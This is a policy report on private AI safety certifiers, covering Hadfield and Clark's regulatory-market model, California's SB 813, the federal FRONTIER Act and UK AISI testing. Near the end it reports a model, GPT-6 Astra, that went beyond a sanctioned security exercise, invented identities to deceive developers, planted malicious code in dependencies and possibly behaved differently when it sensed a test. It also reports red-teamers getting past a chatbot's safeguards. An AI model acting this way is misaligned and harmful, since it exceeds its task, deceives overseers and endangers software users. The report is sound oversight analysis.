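# Private Regulators for AI Safety: Costs, Benefits and Competition among Certifiers

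## What private AI safety regulators are and how the market is meant to work

A private regulator for AI safety is a company or non-profit that sets safety requirements for AI developers, checks whether they comply and may penalise them when they do not. A developer here means any company that trains or deploys the AI system being examined. Unlike in ordinary government regulation, the developer chooses and pays its regulator. Private regulators also differ from ordinary consultancies because a government licenses them and can withdraw the licence.

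*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), an article in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, gives the fullest account of how such a system could work. Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. In what they call a regulatory market, developers must buy regulation from one of several competing private regulators licensed by the government. American lawmakers have taken up parts of the idea, sometimes in a voluntary form, as in California's bill SB 813.

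A certifier is a private body that examines a developer and reports whether it meets a safety standard. A certifier that also writes technical requirements for its clients and can punish breaches is a private regulator. In American bills, a certifier that a government has licensed or designated is called an independent verification organization, or IVO. The licensing agency is the public body that approves certifiers, checks their work and can withdraw approval.

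Two worries often come up about private regulation. The first is capture, in which a regulator's decisions favour the firms it oversees over the public. Hadfield and Clark say this can happen through lobbying, campaign money, overlapping professional networks and dependence on information that only the industry can supply, as well as through bribery. The second worry is a race to the bottom. Certifiers paid by the firms they examine can win clients by asking less of them, so each has a reason to ask slightly less than its rivals, and standards fall across the market.

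### Who chooses the examiner and who pays

The ways to get a risky product examined differ most in who chooses the examiner and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer, which uses its own staff | The developer | A company's internal safety testers |
| Hired auditor | The developer | The developer | An outside testing group under contract |
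| Competing licensed regulators | The developer, from a list that a government has approved | The developer | The model of Hadfield and Clark |
| Single industry body | Nobody: firms must belong to the one body for their trade | Member firms, through fees | FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers |
| Government agency | The legislature | Mostly taxpayers | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

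In a regulatory market, as with hired auditors, the developer chooses and pays its regulator, an arrangement known as client-pays. The difference is that the developer must choose from a list of regulators licensed by the government, which sets the result they must deliver and can remove those that perform poorly. If the licence is removed or becomes a formality, the regulatory market becomes a market for hired auditors again. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, makes the same distinction in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026). It calls OpenAI's spring 2026 proposal the weakest of the three it compares, because OpenAI would let developers retain their own auditor instead of a licensed evaluator subject to rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence.

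A single industry body would end the developer's choice of regulator and with it the temptation to choose a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an earlier version of the 2026 argument, object that membership organisations behave more like political bodies than like firms. They work through committees, votes and consensus, and once one body's standard dominates a field, it has little reason to keep improving it. This is a fair point about innovation, but it does not address leniency, where a single body has the advantage that developers cannot leave it for an easier one.

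Real systems can fit more than one row of the table. The FAA is a government agency, but under a scheme that followed a 2004 rule change, it delegates much of its certification work to units inside the aircraft makers, which select and manage the units' staff. Clark and Hadfield consider this effectively self-regulation. They insist that their own model is different because the regulator must be independent of the firm and because the government, not the industry, decides what regulation has to achieve.

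### From a book about law to a proposal for AI

Hadfield devised the model for legal infrastructure in general rather than for AI. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, she says her interest dates from the mid-2000s, when she began to think that nineteenth- and twentieth-century lawmaking could not keep up with technology and global trade. She set out the model in *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), in the chapter "Markets for rules". According to a summary by SIOE, a society of institutional economists, private providers would compete to supply legal infrastructure and government would regulate those providers ("superregulation"). The book also gave a warning that critics repeat today. In a passage highlighted by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2017), Hadfield compared private regulators with private prisons and private highways, and wrote that weak government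 oversight "could quickly gobble up the potential benefits".

The model departs from outcome standards, an older reform that regulators have used for decades. An outcome standard sets the result to be achieved and leaves the method open. Usually each regulated firm designs its own way of reaching the target, as Hadfield explains in the abstract of *Superregulation*. She gives that design work to independent private regulators, who compete to sell it. In the interview she uses factory smoke to show the difference. A government in the 1970s might have told every factory which scrubber to install in its chimney. Under an outcome standard, the government sets the permitted level of pollution at the top of the chimney and lets the factory decide how to meet it. In a regulatory market the government still sets the level, but the factory has to choose among approved outside firms that specialize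 in finding good methods, instead of relying on its own.

Clark and Hadfield applied this to AI in a preprint released in December 2019, when Clark was policy director at OpenAI and Hadfield was working with the company under contract. Their worked example was commercial drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with tiny changes to what the camera sees. By the time the article appeared in 2026, Clark had moved to Anthropic, and the worked example had become red-teaming of the most capable AI models, meaning organised attempts to make a model misbehave. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* reports that 33 experts met at a workshop in April 2024 to plan how a government might put the scheme into practice. They concluded that government capacity, market infrastructure such as licensing and insurance, and pilot projects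 all needed further work.

### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark argue for a regulatory market because they see two failings in existing AI policy, a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is that neither the law nor official guidance specifies in detail what a developer's system has to do. Rules in other industries are more specific. Under Canada's toy rules, for example, a sample of a doll's fabric held at 45 degrees to a flame fails if it catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nothing comparable exists for a "fair", "robust" or "explainable" AI system. The EU's AI Act and the voluntary American framework direct developers to identify, assess and reduce risks, but don't specify how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable. Governments expect private standard-setting bodies to supply this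 detail, but in Hadfield and Clark's view those bodies have so far produced more procedure. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set itself objectives such as fairness and document its progress towards them, which leaves every technical decision to the business.

Private standards also have a democratic deficit. How much risk a society should accept in return for a useful technology is a political question, but the engineers on a standards committee don't answer to voters, and most of them work for the companies that will adopt the standard. The public also has to pay to read the standards. The two authors spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had produced by the summer of 2022. They accept that private standards did no harm to democracy in the case of steam boilers, for which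 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards in 1836. But everyone agreed that boilers on riverboats should not explode, and there is less agreement about what counts as discrimination by a hiring algorithm.

The two arguments are not equally strong for AI safety in the narrow sense. Hadfield and Clark's best example of a democratic deficit is discrimination, whereas a model that helps someone make a biological weapon looks more like the exploding boiler, a harm that everyone wants to prevent. The political question that remains is how much delay, cost and lost usefulness the public should bear to reduce a small risk further. The technical deficit applies fully to catastrophic risks, but China, which Hadfield and Clark include in their survey, complicates the argument. It turned its rules on generative AI into numerical tests fairly quickly. A model must refuse at least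 95 per cent of a bank of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a bank of permitted ones. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect of these tests on the quality and cost of AI systems remains unknown. Still, the Chinese example suggests that a state can write detailed technical requirements when it wants to, and that writing good ones and keeping them current is harder.

Under this proposal, elected governments decide on the outcomes, and private regulators work out the technical means of achieving them. The first part addresses the democratic deficit and the second the technical deficit. Competition for customers gives investors a reason to fund the private regulators.

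### How the model works

First, a government sets an outcome without saying how to reach it. The outcome may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as the traceability of bank transactions.

Would-be regulators then apply for a licence and must show the licensing agency that their approach delivers the outcome. The agency licenses several regulators in each field, and these may be for-profit companies or non-profits.

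The law requires every developer in the field to sign a contract with one of the licensed regulators. This contract and a government authorisation give the regulator its power to impose requirements and collect fines. It can write rules and send inspectors, as a public agency would, but Hadfield and Clark hope mainly for new regulatory technology. A regulator of self-driving cars might require a continuous data feed from the vehicles and run its own software on it to detect dangerous behaviour before an accident. A regulator of banks might prescribe a particular mathematical technique for protecting customers' data, or it might invite each bank to propose a technique, which the regulator would then try to break.

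A developer that finds its regulator slow or expensive may switch to another. This competition is supposed to keep prices down and push regulators to invest in better methods.

The agency supervises the regulators and mostly leaves the developers to them. It might compare accident rates among cars overseen by different regulators, randomly sample transactions from the banks that one regulator supervises, or stage attacks on drones to test whether a regulator's security rules work. The scheme depends heavily on these back-checks, which are second, independent examinations of a sample of a certifier's work. If a regulator fails, the agency can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Hadfield and Clark expect this to be easier than direct regulation, because the agency could concentrate on five or ten regulators instead of supervising a thousand companies.

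The scheme can also work across borders without a treaty, so that each country keeps its own goals and companies face fewer separate inspections. In one of the article's examples, seven private regulators offer to check that face-recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes jury-like panels of people. Country A licenses all seven. Country B licenses all except the one that uses panels, which it does not trust. Country C doubts that checking training data is enough, so it licenses only the regulators that use statistical tests or panels. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, while a company that prefers the panels must either give up selling in Country B or hire a second regulator.

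No industry runs the complete model, as Hadfield says in the Cognitive Revolution interview, but a medical device programme that she and Clark describe has many of its features. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the report of a single private auditor, whom the device maker chooses and pays. Officials sit in on some audits to check the auditor. By August 2018 the programme had 14 auditing organisations, some still on probation, and the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711 in about a year and a half. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge whether the programme worked. They also noted that governments still write the standards, which can be highly prescriptive. The auditors therefore sell inspection rather than their own methods, so the programme cannot show whether competition produces better methods.

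### The example of bioweapon risk

The main worked example in the 2026 article is the danger that someone could use a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, to create a biological weapon. Developers already test for this, using both their own staff and outside groups. Hadfield and Clark name the non-profits METR and Apollo Research and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which Anthropic hired in 2023. They object that the public has no control over the criteria, because each company decides for itself what counts as an adequate test.

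In their version, a government first announces when it expects to license independent red-teaming companies and the date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a paid contract with one of them. The requirement covers developers that publish their models openly as well as those that keep them closed.

The government then appoints a group of experts to act as the licensing agency. Because nobody yet knows how to quantify this risk, the group starts from a general principle. A red-teaming company qualifies if its work warrants high confidence that a model does not help non-state actors produce certain dangerous toxins, even when skilled people try hard to bypass its safeguards. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and which attacks count as state of the art. They give early guidance to likely applicants, rule on the first applications, and then re-examine the licensed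 companies, fairly often at first. As they gain experience, they add further requirements or specific metrics.

Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to attract funding once it is clear that AI companies will have to buy their services. Research groups that are now small non-profits would either attract much larger donations or become companies and seek investors.

The example shows how the institutions fit together, but it stretches the notion of an outcome. With cars, the agency can count accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many. With biological weapons, it cannot wait for attacks and compare rates, so it has to judge whether a regulator's testing methods justify confidence. Hadfield and Clark call this a focus on outcome measures, but it is closer to an expert review of how well each company does its red-teaming. It requires the agency to know a good deal about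 a subject that government was supposed to know too little about.

### What the regulators compete on

The whole design depends on the claim that developers compare regulators by the cost and efficiency of their services, while regulators do not compete on quality, which Hadfield and Clark define as "the extent to which they achieve public goals". This claim appears in nearly the same words in 2019 and 2026. To get and keep a licence, a regulator must demonstrate that its approach achieves the outcomes the government has set, so developers can choose only among regulators that have passed the same test.

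In an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hadfield described a market in which providers of regulation compete on "cost and quality". The later wording is more careful for a subject like safety, where the service is meant to protect people other than the developer buying it. The developer may well judge quality from its own point of view.

The earlier drone example shows how healthy competition would work. Training the drone's software on many doctored images helps it resist them, but the training is expensive and can make the drone worse at its ordinary work. A private regulator that finds a way to reach the required level of resistance with less computing, or with a smaller loss of performance, can offer its clients a lower total cost and take business from its rivals. The public remains just as well protected, because the government still sets the required level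 of resistance.

A regulator can also offer a lower bill by demanding less resistance, however, and to the client the two offers can look identical. Only the licensing agency has the duty and, ideally, the means to tell them apart. The claim that regulators do not compete on quality therefore depends on good enforcement. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this in the preprint when they discuss credit rating agencies, writing that without strong oversight private regulators may only "compete" by lowering their standards.

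The basic model does not reward a regulator for exceeding its licence conditions, since its customers are not paying for more safety than the law requires. Some proposed additions would create that reward. An agency could publish its findings so that safety-minded clients can choose regulators with good records, or it could give an especially effective regulator exclusive access to part of the market for a period. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Hadfield proposes a licence that requires state-of-the-art protection. A regulator with a better technique would then have a reason to show it to the agency and point out that its competitors lag behind, which would raise the standard for everyone. Regulators would then be competing on quality, but for the agency's approval rather than the developer's.

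### What the claim requires

The licence can hold quality fixed only if the agency can measure the outcomes, the threat to revoke a licence is believable, several regulators operate in the same field, and developers can switch between them easily.

Measurement is easiest where harm is frequent and visible, as with road accidents. "Public confidence in road safety", which Hadfield and Clark offer as a possible principle for self-driving cars, is much harder to attribute to one regulator. Rare disasters are even harder to measure. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief strategy officer, concedes in the Cognitive Revolution interview that some AI harms have no incident reporting system, and that in other cases the first incident could be so terrible that a record of compliance would be no comfort. He would have liked SB 813 to be amended to exclude the very largest harms. Fathom has since argued that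 verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser ones, and that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one". The bioweapon example is both compulsory and competitive, a combination that even Fathom, which advocates the model, treats with caution.

A threat to revoke a private regulator's licence is credible only if the system can do without that regulator. Hadfield and Clark cite credit rating agencies as a warning. So many US financial rules came to refer to the ratings of approved agencies that a threat to withdraw approval carried little weight. An AI regulator that supervised most of the large developers could become indispensable in the same way, which is one reason Hadfield and Clark would let governments cap a regulator's market share. The government agency that licenses the regulators also needs money,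 political backing and its own technical staff. Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme reduces the difficulty of recruiting experts into government but does not remove it.

The number of regulators depends on the number of customers. Each regulator needs several clients to survive, and it has no reason to invest unless it could lose some of them. Hadfield and Clark say a competitive market of regulators will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. Collusion between regulators would also defeat the purpose of having a market.

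Some evidence on switching between regulators comes from England and Wales, where a 2007 act put a government-appointed board in charge of approving the bodies that regulate lawyers. Clark and Hadfield write in the preprint that this scheme has all the features of their proposal. Nine approved regulators were in place, but they barely competed. Each was tied to a professional title such as solicitor or barrister, which required its own long training, so an individual lawyer could hardly switch, and the regulators went on much as before. For drones, Clark and Hadfield suggest making switching easier by requiring a regulator that loses a client to hand over its test sets and results for that client, so that the new regulator need not start again.

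A developer that can easily switch regulators may leave one because it is wasteful or because it is strict. The model depends on easy switching to keep prices down, but this also allows certifier shopping, the practice of seeking several opinions or changing certifier to get a favourable result. Hadfield and Clark do not propose to restrict switching. They rely on the agency to notice when a regulator is skimping on its work to win business, and to revoke its licence.

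## What the laws and bills of 2026 provide

California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) each adopt part of the regulatory market model. Under SB 813, California will approve certifiers, but developers do not have to use them. The federal bill, which Congress has not passed, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed certifier, which could recommend changes but not order them.

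SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, and the enacted text is on GovBuddy's legislation-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two separate examinations. In a yearly compliance audit, an outside auditor would check whether a developer follows its published safety plan, known in the bill as a frontier AI framework. In a continuing assessment, an IVO would judge whether that framework and the way the developer applies it are good enough.

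| | SB 813 (enacted) | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | Yes, continuously, for very large frontier developers |
| Who chooses the certifier? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The developer, at market rates and never by result | The developer, never by result | No express rule; presumably the developer |
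| Who licenses the certifier? | California's Government Operations Agency | Nobody | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What may the certifier see? | Whatever the client agrees to show | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The same, but the security rules must be narrow and the IVO must report any material limit |
| Who receives the report? | The client; the state receives only a yearly report about the IVO itself | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to officials | The Under Secretary and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
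| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing under this law | Possible penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections and publication; a possible emergency order if the risk is imminent |

### California's list of approved certifiers

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how certifiers apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose the title. Applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and whether a client could control their conclusions. An IVO may charge "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result of the assessment.

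The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. The grounds include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. They do not include the safety record of the systems the IVO has examined, although that record is the main thing a licensing agency monitors in Hadfield and Clark's design.

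Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire an IVO, or open their records to one they do hire. Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, funding and governance, but nobody has to tell the state what an IVO found at a particular company. SB 813 does not stop a developer that gets a bad result from keeping it private and trying another certifier.

The bill was originally much closer to a regulatory market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of its successive versions. Under the first, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. To qualify, an organisation would have needed a plan that ensured acceptable mitigation of risk from the AI models it certified. It would have set its own requirements for those models and withdrawn certificates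 from any that failed to meet them. Developers would have joined voluntarily, in return for a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care.

Legislators then replaced the Attorney General with a new AI commission, and later replaced the commission with the existing agency. The enacted law has no commission, no liability shield and no power to charge certifiers fees to cover the cost of supervising them, so many descriptions of the bill are out of date. GovBuddy's summary, dated 15 September, still describes the commission and its fees, although the bill text below it contains neither. Commentary from August that treated the bill as dead is also out of date, since the state senate accepted the final amendments 37–0 on 30 August.

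For a time, SB 813 would have taken effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405, a separate bill to register AI auditors. The final text drops that condition. It still defines an "AI auditor", and one clause still refers to registering with the agency, although the law now uses the term "designation" everywhere else.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of duties, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The lowest tier covers every "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. These companies must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, but they do not need an outside examiner.

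A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together also have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer must publish and follow a framework and undergo the yearly compliance audit. The IVO assessment applies only to a "very large" frontier developer, which has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period.

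A company enters the top tier only if it meets both financial tests, so spending alone isn't enough. Suppose a start-up raises $12 billion from investors, spends it all on training over three years and earns $2 billion from customers. It would need a compliance audit but no IVO, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

The Under Secretary, a new official in the Department of Commerce who would run the scheme, may raise the thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, which let developers reach a given capability with less computing and less money. If a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, bringing its developer under the Act would require new legislation.

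All the examinations concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The scheme therefore does not cover discrimination by a hiring algorithm, Hadfield and Clark's main example of the democratic deficit.

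### A compliance audit and an assessment of adequacy

The difference between the two examinations matters most when a developer has set itself an easy target. Suppose its framework promises two days of testing whether a model will help with biological weapons. The compliance auditor would check whether the developer did that testing, while the IVO would have to decide whether two days was enough.

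For the compliance audit, the developer hires an auditor with demonstrated competence and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and interview staff, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor's report must cover the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the framework.

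The developer receives this report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the federal Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have asked for such reports. The bill is inconsistent about whether the government sees the full report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version.

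The IVO assessment gives the developer less control over the timing. The IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore has no formal chance to get a finding softened before the government sees it, although the two can discuss it during the assessment. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

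Between reports, the IVO must alert the government and the developer within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. New capabilities in a model could prompt such an alert, as could the discovery that the developer's account of its corrections was misleading.

The Under Secretary may also order extra assessments at any time, to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, to see whether a developer has made recommended corrections, or to respond to a change in risk. The order can go to "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one that did the original work, so this power would allow back-checks. But the bill requires neither regular checks nor a second IVO, so an Under Secretary could leave the power unused or ask the original IVO to confirm its own conclusions.

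Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, required large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO both to verify compliance with their frameworks and to judge whether the frameworks were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Department of Commerce, would have issued the licences. By July, Obernolte and Trahan had assigned the compliance audit to auditors who needed no licence, and only very large developers had to retain an IVO.

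### Licensing and conflicts of interest

The bill leaves most of the rules on independence to the Under Secretary. Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue regulations on how IVOs obtain licences, manage conflicts of interest and disclose their sources of funding and revenue. IVOs would also have to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry.

An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the industry and submit a plan. The plan sets out the tests, measurements and subcontractors the applicant will use, its examiners' qualifications, and how it will prescribe corrections, check that developers make them and keep its methods current. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular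 risks can advise on these decisions.

This follows Hadfield and Clark's model closely, but the result the government sets is imprecise. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both, so a more useful model may be allowed to carry more risk. Unless the regulations settle questions such as how many lives a medical discovery is worth, an IVO will have to decide them. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of choice.

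The rules on losing a licence are stricter than California's. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proves materially misleading, if it loses its independence or seriously departs from its plan, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified fails to reach an acceptable level of mitigation. It can keep the licence by proving that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer is to blame for not making it, so it has a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

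The bill is less strict about how IVOs are paid than about how compliance auditors are paid. Its ban on paying by result appears only in the section on the compliance audit. The section on IVOs does not specify who pays, although a developer that must "retain" an IVO will presumably pay it. The Under Secretary could set payment rules for IVOs in the conflict-of-interest regulations. The bill also does not limit how often a developer may change its IVO or require it to explain why. A developer that dislikes its IVO's reports could switch to another licensed body, and the new IVO would have no duty to consult the old one.

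The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. Developers must have an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. Even if the first licence came on the same day as the regulations, a very large developer could go without an IVO for about eighteen months after enactment. If no suitable applicant came forward, the duty to have one would never begin. The bill provides fees to pay for a register of large developers, but none for the harder work of licensing and supervising IVOs.

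### What happens after a bad report

When a report recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If officials think the developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary can review the full text.

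The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a reporting duty or misrepresenting its response, but the bill does not list rejecting the IVO's advice as a punishable breach. A developer could write that it disagrees, receive an opinion that its safeguards are inadequate, publish a redacted version and continue without making the corrections. The Under Secretary must write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not apply its daily penalty to breaches of those regulations.

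The compliance audit is narrower but may lead more directly to a penalty. The section that requires the audit also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so an auditor who finds a serious breach has found evidence of a violation punishable by up to $1 million a day. This gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for those frameworks, due within 180 days of enactment, would have to prevent developers from promising too little.

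Even the maximum penalty is modest for the companies concerned. A very large developer that refused to hire an IVO for a whole year would owe up to $365 million for that violation, less than 4 per cent of the minimum three-year development spending for the top tier. The Attorney General could also seek a court order to make the developer comply.

Much stronger powers apply when the danger is imminent. If an IVO determines that a model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use, without advance notice if there is no time to give it. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts. Disobeying an order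 costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary can act without waiting for an IVO, and a referral does not oblige the Secretary to act. A public official rather than the certifier therefore makes the decision that could cost a developer billions, which makes the scheme easier to defend than one in which a private company could shut down another company's product. The scheme also leaves a wide gap between publishing an unfavourable report and stopping a model that presents an imminent danger, and most safety problems are likely to fall in that gap.

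### Regulatory market or hired auditing

The IVO assessment in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to the regulatory market. Clients must buy the assessment but can choose among licensed providers, the standard is defined by results, and a provider can lose its licence when its clients fall short. But an IVO is still a certifier rather than a private regulator, because it cannot impose binding requirements or fine a client. It makes recommendations, refers violations to prosecutors and leaves enforcement to the state.

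The compliance audit in the same bill is a compulsory form of hired auditing. The developer can choose any competent auditor, who needs no licence, and the auditor checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote. SB 813 keeps hired auditing voluntary but adds government approval. The government does not approve a certifier for achieving a stated level of safety in either case.

The White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker still. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor commitment is the plainest form of hired auditing, since the companies have no legal duty to engage one.

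Connecticut chose a pilot of up to five IVOs. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The cap on IVOs could let officials study each one closely, but it also means that the state, rather than demand from developers, limits how many can compete.

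### State laws and the prospects of the federal bill

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for third-party auditing and independent verification of catastrophic risk, transparency, or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets state frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the Act passed, Illinois could no longer enforce an auditing requirement of its own for catastrophic risk. SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no obligations on developers.

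Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal law, an arrangement known as floor preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the revision would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. That would end the partnership behind the July bill, for which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

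Under the July version, an IVO could sell much the same examination to every very large developer in the country. If federal law set only a minimum, a state could require a stricter examination, and certifiers might have to satisfy several licensing agencies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a panel at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued for one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, defended the states' freedom to respond to new risks and objected to a three-year ban on state laws. The three-year limit comes from the broader June package, whereas the July bill's ban has no end date.

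Obernolte said on 17 September that he hoped for a hearing on the bill in November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte thought Congress might combine it with eleven other AI bills for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place. The item on the bill in Lau and colleagues' November review covers the rewriting but mentions no hearing. By 29 November Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, and on 2 December Keith still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

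## What private certification could gain in speed and expertise

Supporters of private certifiers say they can hire better people than a government agency, update their tests faster and attract investment in new testing methods. These gains have different causes. Better hiring depends on freedom to set pay, which a private body would have even without rivals. Speed depends mostly on keeping the details of tests out of legislation, which a public examiner can also do. Investment depends on a guaranteed supply of customers and on competition, which gives certifiers a reason to spend their income on better methods.

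### Hiring people who understand the models

Hadfield and Clark want engineers and safety researchers to leave AI companies and start regulatory businesses. They suggest, for example, that the people who built self-driving cars may be the best ones to design the technology that keeps those cars safe. A government agency with fixed pay scales and slow recruitment would struggle to attract such people. A private certifier can offer higher salaries and shares, which could become valuable once the law required developers to hire certifiers.

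The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what a government can do without those advantages. AISI, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their release. Its website lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, its employees can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

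AISI's staff worked quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in global networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In the spring, its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such results with the companies so they can fix the weaknesses.

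In September the AI Security Institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the model's cyberattack filters switched off. The researchers asked the model only to complete a security exercise in a simulated environment, but it also attacked software outside the exercise, inventing identities to deceive developers and planting malicious code in projects that other programs rely on (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The institute warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

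A government can therefore recruit capable examiners, at least on this scale. Ball (2025) argues for competing private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but he concedes in a footnote that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff. He therefore leaves hiring off his list of problems specific to government.

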